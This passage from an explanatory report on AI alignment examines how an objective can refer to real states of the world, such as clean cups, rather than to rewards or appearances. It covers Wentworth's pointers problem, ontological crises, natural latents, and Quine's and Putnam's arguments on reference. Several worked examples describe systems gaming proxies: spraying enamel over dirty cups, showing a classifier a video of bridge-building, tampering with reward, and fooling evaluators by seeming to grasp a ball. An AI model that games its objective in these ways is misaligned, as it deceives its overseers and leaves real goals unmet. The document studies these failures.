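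Earlier training also mattered. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another, and the agents kept their preference for features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and were slower to value the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the objects could change the final preferences considerably. The examples in the last stage of training therefore did not determine what an agent pursued, even when the reward was correct throughout. These were small networks in simple mazes, and large language models may behave differently.

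## Objectives stated over states of the world

An operator who wants a clean cup does not want a reward signal, a photograph of a clean cup or a mistaken belief that the cup is clean. A designer could try to build this preference into the objective itself. A world-state objective scores how the world is, whatever the system observes or receives as payment. Its usual form is a utility function

$$U : S \to \mathbb{R}$$

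which assigns a number to every possible state of the world in S. If U is 1 when the cup is clean and 0 when it is dirty, a robot gains nothing by holding a photograph in front of its camera.

Discussions of advanced AI often assume an objective stated over states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for example, sets aside today's reinforcement learners, which might hijack their own reward, and considers future systems whose utility function values states of affairs. Designers can easily write such a function if they also write the system's model of its environment. Hibbard describes this as common practice.

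People's ordinary concerns are about the world too. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago has a happy life, even though the person hoping may never find out. He also imagines an AI system that learns only from what people notice. It shows them pictures of possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. People rank worlds low when they see mass graves on the news, but they can't mark down a world for a massacre that nobody reported. The system may infer that people want massacres kept out of the news.

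### The pointers problem

Wentworth states the difficulty for a simplified person who reasons perfectly about probabilities. This person has a causal model of the world, a network of linked variables. A few variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the person's eyes. Most are latent variables, which the person infers and never directly observes. Cups, germs and other people's happiness are all latent. The person chooses the action a that maximises

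$$\mathbb{E}_{H}\left[\,u(Z) \mid do(a)\,\right]$$

where H is the person's model, Z stands for its latent variables, and u is the person's utility function. The expression do(a) means that the person performs the action, as opposed to learning that it happened. The person can only maximise an expected value, because they don't know Z.

An AI system has its own model, A, with different variables, Y. It might represent a cup as an arrangement of molecules. To pursue what the person values, it needs a translation φ that takes its own variables to the person's:

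$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\,u(\varphi(Y)) \mid do(a)\,\right]$$

The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, if any, in the AI's model or in the environment correspond to the person's latent variables, and what makes a correspondence correct.

The AI can't easily avoid the translation. Suppose the dishwasher's heater has failed, but the owner still believes that cups come out clean. If the AI calculates with the owner's model, it will run the dishwasher and produce dirty cups. If it instead maximises the owner's later estimate of how clean the cups are, it will make them look clean. To use what it knows about the heater, it has to calculate with its own model, and u has no meaning in that model without φ.

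Watching the owner does not supply it. An owner's choices depend on estimates of Z, including mistaken ones, and reveal nothing about how the owner values things those choices cannot affect. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers on another continent without ever making a decision that shows it. Wentworth concludes that people need an answer to the pointers problem even to define what it would mean for an AI to learn human values, so his question is primarily about what those values refer to, and only secondarily about how to discover them.

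### Two translations of "clean"

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on φ. An owner has labelled 100 cups as clean or not clean. The robot's model describes each cup in terms of chemistry and light, and two translations of "clean" look promising: "no food or germs on the china" and "no marks on the surface". Both describe the cup itself, not a camera image or the owner's opinion. They agree about 98 cups but disagree about a freshly boiled cup with an old tea stain and a spotless-looking cup that someone rinsed in water from a raw chicken.

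The robot then has to produce as many clean cups per hour as it can.

| Method | Cups per hour | No food or germs on the china | No marks on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful washing | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Quick rinse and wipe | 180 | 140 | 150 |
| Spraying white enamel over the dirt | 900 | 0 | 900 |

A robot that knows only about washing and rinsing chooses the quick rinse under either translation, so the wrong translation does no harm. If the robot can also consider the enamel, it will choose the enamel under "no marks on the surface" and produce 900 cups an hour that are unsafe to drink from.

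The 98% figure describes cups found in an ordinary kitchen, so it is weak evidence about cups that a robot makes by searching for the highest score. That search tends to find cases where the translations disagree, because a method that has to satisfy only the easier translation can often score higher than one that satisfies both.

The owner could say that the stained cup is clean and the other disputed cup is not. This would rule out "no marks on the surface", but not every bad translation. "No food or germs on the outermost surface" matches "no food or germs on the china" on all 100 cups, but coating a dirty cup with fresh enamel would satisfy only the first.

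### Variables with no counterpart

Some latent variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be content merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, the AI has nothing to translate.

The AI could often ignore the variable. Suppose a person's utility is 3F + 2G, where F is 1 if their family is safe and G is 1 if the ghosts are happy. If no action affects G, the AI can treat it as a constant and compare actions by F alone.

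Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, gives a harder case: someone who is honest and hard-working because they believe dishonesty and idleness would upset the ghosts of their ancestors. Nearly all of this person's utility depends on G, so treating G as a constant would leave honesty with almost no value. The person would presumably find other reasons to be honest after losing the belief. But they might not trust that reaction in advance, and want time and advice before anyone acted on it.

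The person's behaviour may not settle what the objective refers to either. People who light incense for the ghosts might also do it because their neighbours do, or because they like the smell. What the AI should preserve would be different for each motive.

Theories of reference differ on ghosts much as they did on the robot "birds" in Florida. If people introduced the word "ghost" with the description "spirit of a dead person", a hybrid theorist will say it refers to nothing. A purely causal theorist could say it refers to whatever caused the sightings, such as draughts and shadows. That would give the AI a counterpart for "ghost", but draughts and shadows cannot be happy, so u would still assign them no value.

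Other variables, such as Demski's example of depression, have too many partial counterparts in the AI's model. People often speak of depression as one hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think the symptoms reinforce one another with no single condition behind them. An AI that models only the symptoms might translate "less depression" as fewer symptoms, milder symptoms or weaker links between them. Someone who wants to be rid of depression has not chosen among these. Demski suggests that the AI should use whichever estimate the person would trust to track depression better than their own judgement, as they might trust an eminent psychiatrist. The correct translation then depends partly on the person's standards for a good one.

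### When the system's own model changes

A system can face the same problem without a second party. Its ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to model the world. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that programmers may write a goal in terms of one ontology, which the agent may later replace with a better one. The agent then faces an ontological crisis, because its goal may have no definite meaning in the new ontology. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the same phrase for cases where the objects people value turn out to be missing from a better model.

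De Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but if the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. A goal stated over observations avoids this problem because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent learns. But he rejects such goals because any reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that people want in the environment.

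He proposes a translation φ that takes each state in the new ontology to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The agent values a new state by averaging the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations between the two models, one in each direction. It translates a state from one model into the other, uses the second model to predict an action's effect, and translates the result back. The more closely the two models' predictions match, both for the effects of actions and for what the agent would see, the better the pair of translations.

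The paper's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program matches each end, and each square next to an end, with its counterpart in the old corridor. It divides the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

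Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square. In the old corridor, this square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the new five-square corridor these are different squares. The published translation assigns a utility of 1 to the square next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left. The programmers might have meant either, and the similarity between the two models does not show which, so the qua problem arises again.

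de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is impractical for large models, and presents it as a way to start a discussion. It also relies entirely on structure and observations. Suppose a model includes a coin under a lid that nobody can lift, and which side is up never affects anything else. A translation that exchanges heads and tails would score as well as one that does not, even if the goal was for the coin to show heads.

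### Diamonds and bridges

His institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned the difficulty into a design exercise. The task is to describe an agent that, even given unlimited computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. MIRI chose diamond because it seems far simpler than human values: it consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But the agent must still recognise carbon after it learns that atoms have parts, and it must not accept a picture of a diamond as the real thing. MIRI's 2016 research agenda discusses the general problem under the name "environmental goals", meaning goals about the environment rather than about sensory data.

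In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers whether examples could teach such a goal. Suppose people want a system to build bridges, and they train a classifier on camera images. The system can satisfy the classifier with a video of bridge-building. People could add such tricks as negative examples, but they won't think of them all in advance.

In a better design, the system first learns a model of the world without reference to any goal. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. A video of a bridge no longer satisfies the objective, because the model represents a screen and no bridge. The design also helps with ontological crises, since people can retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes.

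Another weakness of this design is that people's labelling of the examples is itself a physical event, which the model can represent. The rule "situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" therefore fits the examples at least as well as the intended rule. Negative examples cannot help, because whenever people label a trick as negative, this unintended rule also classifies it as negative. People could refute it only by giving one example both labels. Unlike Cohen's agent with the sheet of paper, this agent doesn't need to run an experiment, because the unintended rule fits from the start.

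Demski suggests that people could instead judge the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying invented examples. A sound bridge in an imaginary world without any labellers satisfies the intended rule but not the bad one. To classify such examples, people must understand the system's descriptions of imaginary worlds, which may be very difficult. The slightly longer rule "whatever people label as bridge-building, including in imaginary worlds" would also pass the test. People might reject that rule if they could read it, but they would then be choosing between descriptions rather than adding another example.

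*Half-baked idea*, an informal forum post, proposes a way to make a system that watches a room of animals through a camera care about the animals, not their images. The designer lists properties that the images show, such as continuous movement at certain speeds, and the system looks for the model of the world that contains the most objects with these properties. Moving patches on the camera's screen have them too, but a model that extends beyond the screen can contain many more such objects. The post acknowledges that this needs a limit on complexity, since a model could otherwise contain any number of invented objects. A commenter objects that the properties might also fit cells and atoms. Even if these problems were solved, the proposal would not depend on pointing alone, because the list partly describes animals.

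### Taking over the person's prior

Wentworth's AI seems to have a choice between the person's model, which may predict badly, and its own, which may lack the variables the person values. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy reply that the AI should adopt the person's utility function and also their prior, which is how likely the person considers each possible account of the world before seeing the evidence.

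Demski argues, from the person's point of view, that the AI should reason from the person's prior. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the AI could make plans that the person has good reason to distrust, even with exactly the right utility function. If the person does trust the AI's methods, an AI that reasoned from the person's prior would come to trust them too, so using that prior loses nothing. Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, including their views on what to do about ghosts, rather than their actual prejudices.

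Kosoy points out that a real person keeps learning, so their values have to apply to many possible accounts of the world. In her proposal, the person starts with a loose core model that says which states are good and leaves open much of how the world works. Each more detailed hypothesis h comes with a map m from its states to the states of the core model, and takes its rewards from there:

$$r_h(s) = r_{\text{core}}(m_h(s))$$

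A hypothesis about molecules therefore has to specify which arrangements of molecules count as a clean cup, so nobody needs to look for a translation afterwards. Even with the same prior as the person, the AI can still do better because it has other sensors and ways of acting, and more computing power.

On this proposal, choosing between translations means choosing between hypotheses. One hypothesis might map unmarked cups to "clean" in the core model, and another might map germ-free cups to it, while both predict the same observations. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when observations cannot distinguish its hypotheses. Wentworth is more hopeful about finding correspondences directly, because he expects different minds to settle on many of the same abstractions. He accepts that for some variables, such as ghosts, the search should return a failure.

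### Learning from people with mistaken beliefs

Beliefs also matter when people give feedback. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluators believed had happened. A learner that accounts for their mistake can infer that they value grasping.

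In their framework, a person cares about certain features, and R is the value they attach to each one. A course of behaviour ξ actually has each feature ω to some degree λ. After an observation o, the person believes that the feature is present to some degree ε. The true value G and the person's feedback F are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad F(o) = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

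The learner receives F, knows λ and ε, and has to work out G.

One of their examples concerns an evaluator of computer code who misses a security flaw. Suppose, using invented scores, that the evaluator gives 2 to a piece of valid code without noticing its flaw. If the evaluator never notices such a flaw anywhere, the feedback fits any value for flaws, including a positive one. But if the evaluator notices the flaw in another piece of valid code and gives it −3, a flaw must be worth −5, because validity is worth 2. The learner can then correct the first score to 2 − 5 = −3, even though the evaluator still hasn't noticed the flaw in that code.

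More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every course of behaviour are a weighted sum of combinations of features that people have believed they saw. People may make many mistakes, as long as their beliefs vary enough and the learner knows what those beliefs were. Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. In another example, a learner needs a child's reactions to four stories to find how much she likes each of four features, but only three if it already knows that she likes scary stories exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons.

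These results assume that the learner knows λ and ε, which contain the mapping from features to the world. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" would also satisfy their definitions, but that anyone who knew how good each course of behaviour was would have nothing left to infer. They therefore relax the assumption and let the learner use any model that can represent every combination of values and feedback the true model allows, provided the ambiguity also disappears in that model. It is enough that a linear translation exists from the learner's features to the person's and matches both the facts and the person's beliefs, even if nobody writes it down.

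This reduces what the designer has to specify. If the conditions hold, every set of values that fits the feedback gives the same G, so it does not matter which internal feature of the system stands for "clean". Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from inside a large pretrained AI model, and perhaps simulating the person's beliefs with a prompt or with an earlier, less capable version. They have not tested this, and they call the simulation of beliefs the most speculative part. A mistake in that simulation could lead the learner to infer the wrong values. For example, if an owner approves of an enamelled cup because they think it is clean china, a learner that wrongly assumes they know about the enamel will conclude that they like enamel.

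### Locating a person by a signature

Other proposals try to define the person mathematically, without words such as "person" or "clean". They use a formal locator, which picks out a person or a record in the universe by its physical or informational signature.

Paul Christiano's indirect normativity (2012) starts from records of a person, such as brain scans and logs of behaviour. The simplest programs that would produce these records mathematically define how the person would respond to anything. Christiano then defines a hypothetical situation where the person has an enormous amount of time and computing power to decide what the AI should value. The AI's objective is whatever utility function the person would eventually write down. The AI can't run this calculation, but it can reason about the likely result, as a mathematician can reason about a number without computing it.

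Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question–answer counterfactual interval", uses a file instead of a brain. A computer stores a long string of random data as the "question", and a person later stores an "answer". The formal objective refers to the place where the question occurs in a mathematical description of the universe. It is then defined in terms of what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question, such as one about what the AI should do.

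A random string works well as a signature because the chance that 1,000 unrelated bits match it is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But the same string may exist in a memory chip, in a cable and on a backup disc. If the locator selects the backup and changes only that, the person will still answer the original question. The locator also needs a rule for reading voltages as bits, and a sufficiently contrived rule could let it find the string in a rock. A preference for short rules excludes the rock, since the rule for the rock would have to contain the string itself, but it may not favour the chip over the backup. Christiano's records also have more than one possible source. He later argued that much of the weight might go to programs containing intelligent beings who reproduce the records to influence anyone relying on them.

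Formal locators avoid the regress of headings that arises in the hybrid theory of dubbing. A locator is an unusually precise description whose headings, such as "string" and "shortest program", belong to mathematics, so nobody has to explain them by pointing at samples.

But the locator describes where a goal can be found, not what the goal is about. A goal recorded in someone's brain need not be about brains. The person in Christiano's thought experiment still has to write a utility function that applies to cups, and so has to decide how "clean" relates to whatever the world turns out to consist of. They have far more time to do this than the operator at the sink, and they can use words, try test cases and change their mind.

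### Which candidates a world-state objective removes

A memory cell that holds +1 and the operator's approval are both parts of the world, just as a cup is, so an objective stated over states of the world can still refer to the signal. To exclude the signal, the designer needs a model with separate variables for the cup, the camera image, the operator's belief and the memory cell, and must attach value only to the cup. If the designer can do this, the objective can no longer refer to the signal, and the agent gains nothing from Cohen's sheet of paper or other reward tampering.

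That result depends on where the mapping comes from. If the system learns from labels which of its variables stands for the cup, the labeller's belief is again a possible referent, as it was for the bridge and for the reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the designer writes the mapping by hand, they choose the referent by describing it.

Stating the objective over states of the world does not determine which property of the cup "clean" refers to, because each candidate property is a state of the world. A robot could have an objective about the cup itself, rather than about its camera, its reward or anyone's opinion, and still spray enamel over the dirt because the objective translates "clean" as "no marks on the surface".

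## Inscrutable reference and the appeal to natural properties

The owner of the enamelled cups could show the robot that one translation of "clean" was wrong, because the two translations disagree about some cups. The American philosophers Willard Van Orman Quine and Hilary Putnam constructed rival interpretations of a language that agree about every case, so no further example could rule one out. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. If he was right, pointing cannot fix a referent, and adding a description would not help, since its words have rival interpretations too.

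### Gavagai

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist working out an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "Gavagai" might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life.

These candidates resemble the ones in the kitten's basket. Quine asks whether any evidence could exclude them. A rabbit is present exactly when an undetached rabbit part is, and exactly when a rabbit stage is. If the linguist points and asks "Gavagai?", the speaker will say yes whichever of the three the word means. Pointing carefully at the ear doesn't help, because a finger on the ear is also on a rabbit and on a rabbit stage.

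The linguist might point to the ear, then to the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Since the ear and the tail are different parts, a yes would favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part", but only if the linguist has already translated the speaker's expression for "the same". An encyclopedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, explains that the question "Is this the same rabbit as that?" might equally be "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?". If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the expression could mean "belongs to the same animal as". The speaker's yes then fits every interpretation, because the linguist can offset a change in the translation of "gavagai" by changing the translation of "the same".

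Quine's later argument uses proxy functions, which replace every object with another, one for one. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, gives the example of a function that takes each thing to the whole world minus that thing. "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever remains of the world when something tall is left out. "Harry is tall" is true in the same cases as before. If f is the proxy function, a the original referent of a name, and F the set of things a predicate originally applied to, then

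$$a \in F \iff f(a) \in f(F), \qquad f(F) = \{f(x) : x \in F\}$$

The equivalence holds because f never gives two objects the same proxy.

In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt (1997) points out that Quine's conclusion depends on assuming that the only facts relevant to meaning are which sentences speakers are disposed to accept in which circumstances. Devitt agrees that those facts are too few to determine reference, but he sees no argument for leaving out everything else, such as the speaker's mental states.

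### Putnam's permutation

Putnam made a similar argument against what he called metaphysical realism, a view on which even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. The simplest version of the argument rearranges what the words refer to.

Imagine a world that contains only a cup, a plate and a spoon, named "Cup", "Plate" and "Spoon". The cup and the spoon are dirty, and the cup is on the plate. Now suppose that "Cup" refers to the plate, "Plate" to the spoon and "Spoon" to the cup, and that what the predicates apply to changes in the same way.

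| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup" | The cup | The plate |
| "Plate" | The plate | The spoon |
| "Spoon" | The spoon | The cup |
| "is dirty" | The cup and the spoon | The plate and the cup |
| "is on" | The cup, to the plate | The plate, to the spoon |

"Cup is dirty" is true on both interpretations, since the shifted one makes "Cup" refer to the plate and "is dirty" apply to it. "Cup is on Plate" is true on both, and "Plate is dirty" is false on both. Longer sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "every" also keep their truth values. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, and twenty in more than two billion billion. Nobody could tell from a list of all the true sentences which arrangement the speakers intended.

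Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, starts from an ideal theory that is consistent, simple and correct in every observable prediction. By a theorem of logic, some abstract structure of the same size as the world makes all the theory's sentences true. If we pair each element of that structure with a piece of the world, and let the words refer according to the pairing, the theory is true of the world as well. So if the only requirement on reference is that the ideal theory come out true, that theory cannot be false. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* notes that Putnam did not accept that reference is so radically indeterminate. He rejected metaphysical realism because he thought it led to that conclusion.

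Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, instead blames global descriptivism, the assumption that descriptions can fix the reference of every word at once. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because words like "murder" already have referents. If no words have referents yet, the only constraint is that the whole theory be true, and nearly any world offers countless ways to assign referents that make it true. Lewis concludes that something besides descriptions must help fix reference.

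This affects the claim that a pointing act needs a description. An operator who explains a press by saying "I mean the dish" narrows the candidates only if something other than more words already connects "dish" with dishes.

### "Just more theory"

A causal theorist will say that perception connects "cat" with cats, and not with the neighbour's dog. Putnam replies that how "causes" gets its referent is just as puzzling as how "cat" does. The causal theory is itself a set of sentences, and a permutation that also reinterprets "causes" makes those sentences true too. He can answer any other proposed constraint in the same way, by saying that it is just more theory.

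Devitt and Lewis answer that an interpretation has to assign referents that stand in the right causal relation to the words. Making the sentence "reference depends on causation" come out true is not enough, because the constraint is not itself a sentence. On their view, "cat" refers to cats because of causation, whatever the word "causation" refers to, just as yeast makes bread rise whatever the word "yeast" refers to.

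Lewis also explains why the dispute seems endless. Putnam can always ask how the words in the latest answer came to refer, and anyone who replies has to use more words. The respondent therefore loses by the rules of debate, even if the answer is true and its words refer because of the constraint it describes. This seems right, because Putnam's challenge shows that nobody can explain reference without already referring to things, but not that reference has no explanation.

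By 1997, Devitt thought his own answer was incomplete. "Cat" stands in some causal relation to dogs as well, so he needed to say what is special about its relation to cats. He answered that this relation explains what people do. Suppose a woman thinks "I love that cat" and strokes Nana. Interpreting her thought as about cats, rather than dogs, helps to explain why her hand went to Nana. Likewise, if someone wants y and correctly believes that doing x will get them y, then "y" refers to what they get by doing x.

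This causal answer rules out Fido, the neighbour's dog, but not the candidates closest to Nana the cat. Anyone who strokes Nana also strokes a mammal and an undetached cat part. Devitt doubts that causal theories of this kind can solve the qua problem by themselves. He also admits that he has nothing interesting to add about Putnam's objection that what people call "the cause" of an event depends on their interests. Papic later pressed this objection against Deutsch.

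### Which indeterminacies matter to an agent

An agent chooses by how its objective ranks outcomes, so a reinterpretation matters to it only if the ranking changes. Suppose the robot in the three-object kitchen aims to make "Cup is clean" true. On the shifted interpretation, "Cup" refers to the plate, but "is clean" applies to whatever the shift pairs with a clean thing. The sentence is still true exactly when the cup is clean, so the robot washes the cup. Putnam showed that the method extends to merely possible situations. In an example that Devitt describes, the invented words "cat\*" and "mat\*" apply to cherries and trees in the actual world, yet "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the same possible worlds as "A cat is on a mat".

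In general, let U be an objective on its ordinary interpretation and U\* the same objective after a reinterpretation. If

$$U^*(s) = U(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

then the two recommend the same action whatever the agent believes. A full permutation with compensating changes elsewhere therefore leaves every choice as it was. Without the compensating changes, the choice may be different. If "Cup" shifts to the plate and "is clean" keeps its ordinary meaning, the sentence is already true, because the plate is clean, and the robot leaves the cup dirty.

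Quine's candidate referents can be harmless or harmful in the same way. In an example invented for this report, a system has the objective "maximize rabbits" and can breed either two small rabbits, which weigh 1 kg each and live for two years, or one large rabbit, which weighs 5 kg and lives for eight. A part is a one-gram piece of a rabbit, and a stage is one day of one rabbit's life.

| What the system counts | Two small rabbits | One large rabbit | Choice |
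|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 2 | 1 | Small |
| Rabbit parts | 2,000 | 5,000 | Large |
| Rabbit stages | 1,460 | 2,920 | Large |
| Rabbit parts, with all the parts of one animal counted once | 2 | 1 | Small |

If counting stays the same, "maximize rabbits" and "maximize rabbit parts" favor different animals. In the last row, the number words are reinterpreted to match, which is Quine's compensating change, and both objectives favor the same animals. The linguist could not tell the first row from the last, and breeding rabbits would not require telling them apart.

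Somebody can run an AI system's counting procedure on both outcomes to see which one scores higher, and this shows what the system pursues. Offering the person the same choice could show which objective they meant, and most people who asked for rabbits would take the two small ones.

Designers can therefore ignore many philosophical puzzles about reference, but not grue, the choice between elephants and mammals, or the enamelled cups, because each of these changes how some outcomes rank.

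### Reference magnets

Lewis looks for the missing constraint in the referents themselves, following a suggestion that G. H. Merrill made in 1980. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary, such as Lewis's example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Others mark real similarities, and Lewis holds that these natural properties are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism.

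Eligibility comes in degrees. Mass, charge and the other fundamental properties of physics are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms must be. Being a cat needs a long definition, but a random collection needs a far longer one. Lewis ranks the silver things above the metal things, then the green things, then the grue things. The correct interpretation of a language best balances making the speakers' theory true with giving their words natural referents. So "grue" can still mean grue, because people introduced the word with that definition.

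Magnetism deals easily with the shifted kitchen, because the shifted property is less natural than being dirty. Defining it requires mentioning the pairing of objects as well as the dirt. But magnetism helps little with "gavagai". In a footnote, Lewis grants that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all, and accepts that some moderate indeterminacy will remain.

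Lewis says it would be better to start with the content of thoughts and then move to language, and that he discusses language first only because Putnam did. Scholars still argue about whether Lewis himself held the magnetic theory, and *Lewis on magnetism* is a reply in that dispute.

In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers asks whether naturalness affects reference directly or only through what speakers think. For example, "gold" refers to the element and not to a wider class that includes fool's gold. According to strong magnetism, the element's naturalness helps fix this reference whatever speakers think. According to weak magnetism, naturalness matters because speakers already think of gold as a natural kind, so when they learn the chemical facts they judge that fool's gold is not gold.

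Chalmers favours a mostly weak role for naturalness. It seems to constrain the reference of "mass" more than that of "weight", and "weight" more than "Canberra", and people likewise take mass to be the most natural of the three and Canberra the least. If naturalness could override speakers' considered judgments, "Europe" might refer to a tidy rectangle, and almost everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. He leaves naturalness a limited direct role where a speaker's dispositions run out or are irrational, for example in making "+" mean addition and not quus. He also thinks other things outside speakers' theories must help fix reference, such as conscious experience or a word's role in inference.

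The same reasoning applies to the reward button. "A dirty dish in the sink" is hardly more natural than "Canberra". If naturalness overrode the operator's considered judgment, the press might refer to something more natural, such as a solid object moving downwards, and the operator would be wrong about their own reward. Chalmers thinks naturalness usually works through the speaker's attitudes. If it does so here, the referent depends partly on the operator's attitudes and not on the world alone.

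### Natural abstractions and natural latents

Alignment researchers have a similar idea, in which natural features are the ones that help with prediction. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, holds that some features summarise the physical world well, and that many different minds will learn to use roughly the same ones. If it is true, a person and an AI system have likely referents in common before anybody points at anything.

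Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly identified the possible referents before they heard it. Having a list of possible referents reduces the number of examples needed. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one concept from a list of 1,024, but it takes 1,024 answers to pick out one unrestricted rule over the household robot's ten features.

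Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts are sure to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same environment using different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. X₁ and X₂ are two observable parts of that environment. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in X₁ and X₂.
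2. Mediation: once the value of Alice's latent is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, and the same is true of Bob's.
3. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the value of Alice's latent.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's is one, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) = 0$$

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. In other words, her latent is a function of his, whatever latent he uses.

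The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It is redundant because someone can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas. It mediates between distant portions because, once the temperature is known, the molecules in one reveal almost nothing more about those in the other.

The proof starts from Bob's latent, which must carry everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, or they would still be correlated once its value was known. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice can be sure that her latent translates into any model he might have only if it can be worked out from each part alone.

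The conditions only need to hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By their theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

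For natural latents, this supplies part of what Wentworth wanted from the translation φ between an AI's model and a person's. But not every environment contains a natural latent. A coin under a lid that nobody can lift leaves no trace in anything observable, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a goal about the coin. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is a complete record of every molecule, it determines the temperature, but somebody still has to find the calculation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to which latents.

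The theorem also doesn't distinguish between quantities that always vary together. "A rabbit is here", "an undetached rabbit part is here" and "a rabbit stage is here" are true on the same occasions, so they are interchangeable as latent variables. Alice and Bob could translate each other perfectly without answering Quine's question of whether a word refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages.

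### Do AI models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when they differ in design or when one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that this happens because the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

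To test this, researchers give two models the same inputs and compare the lists of numbers each computes internally. Neighbourhood measures check whether the same inputs get the most similar lists in both models, for example whether a photograph of a cup is close to one of a mug in both. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

Researchers disagree about the results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and says it extends even to the human brain. It also reports no consensus about what the models are converging towards, and says that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend using CKA.

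*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, and so can models with more layers to compare. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), when that study corrected for these effects, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared on global measures but remained on neighbourhood measures. So larger models were more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the correction, arguing that applying it to the best score over many layers can remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

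Models are somewhat similar even before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models with random settings, but only 0.612 between trained ones. The trained models were similar mostly in how they processed their input, and most similar on hard problems where their reasoning failed. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same concepts, though this does not refute the hypothesis.

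In a smaller comparison, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models of one design were more similar to each other on CKA than to a fourth model of a different design. A neighbourhood measure did not separate the fourth model from the other three. Four models are too few to settle much, and the study leaves the question open.

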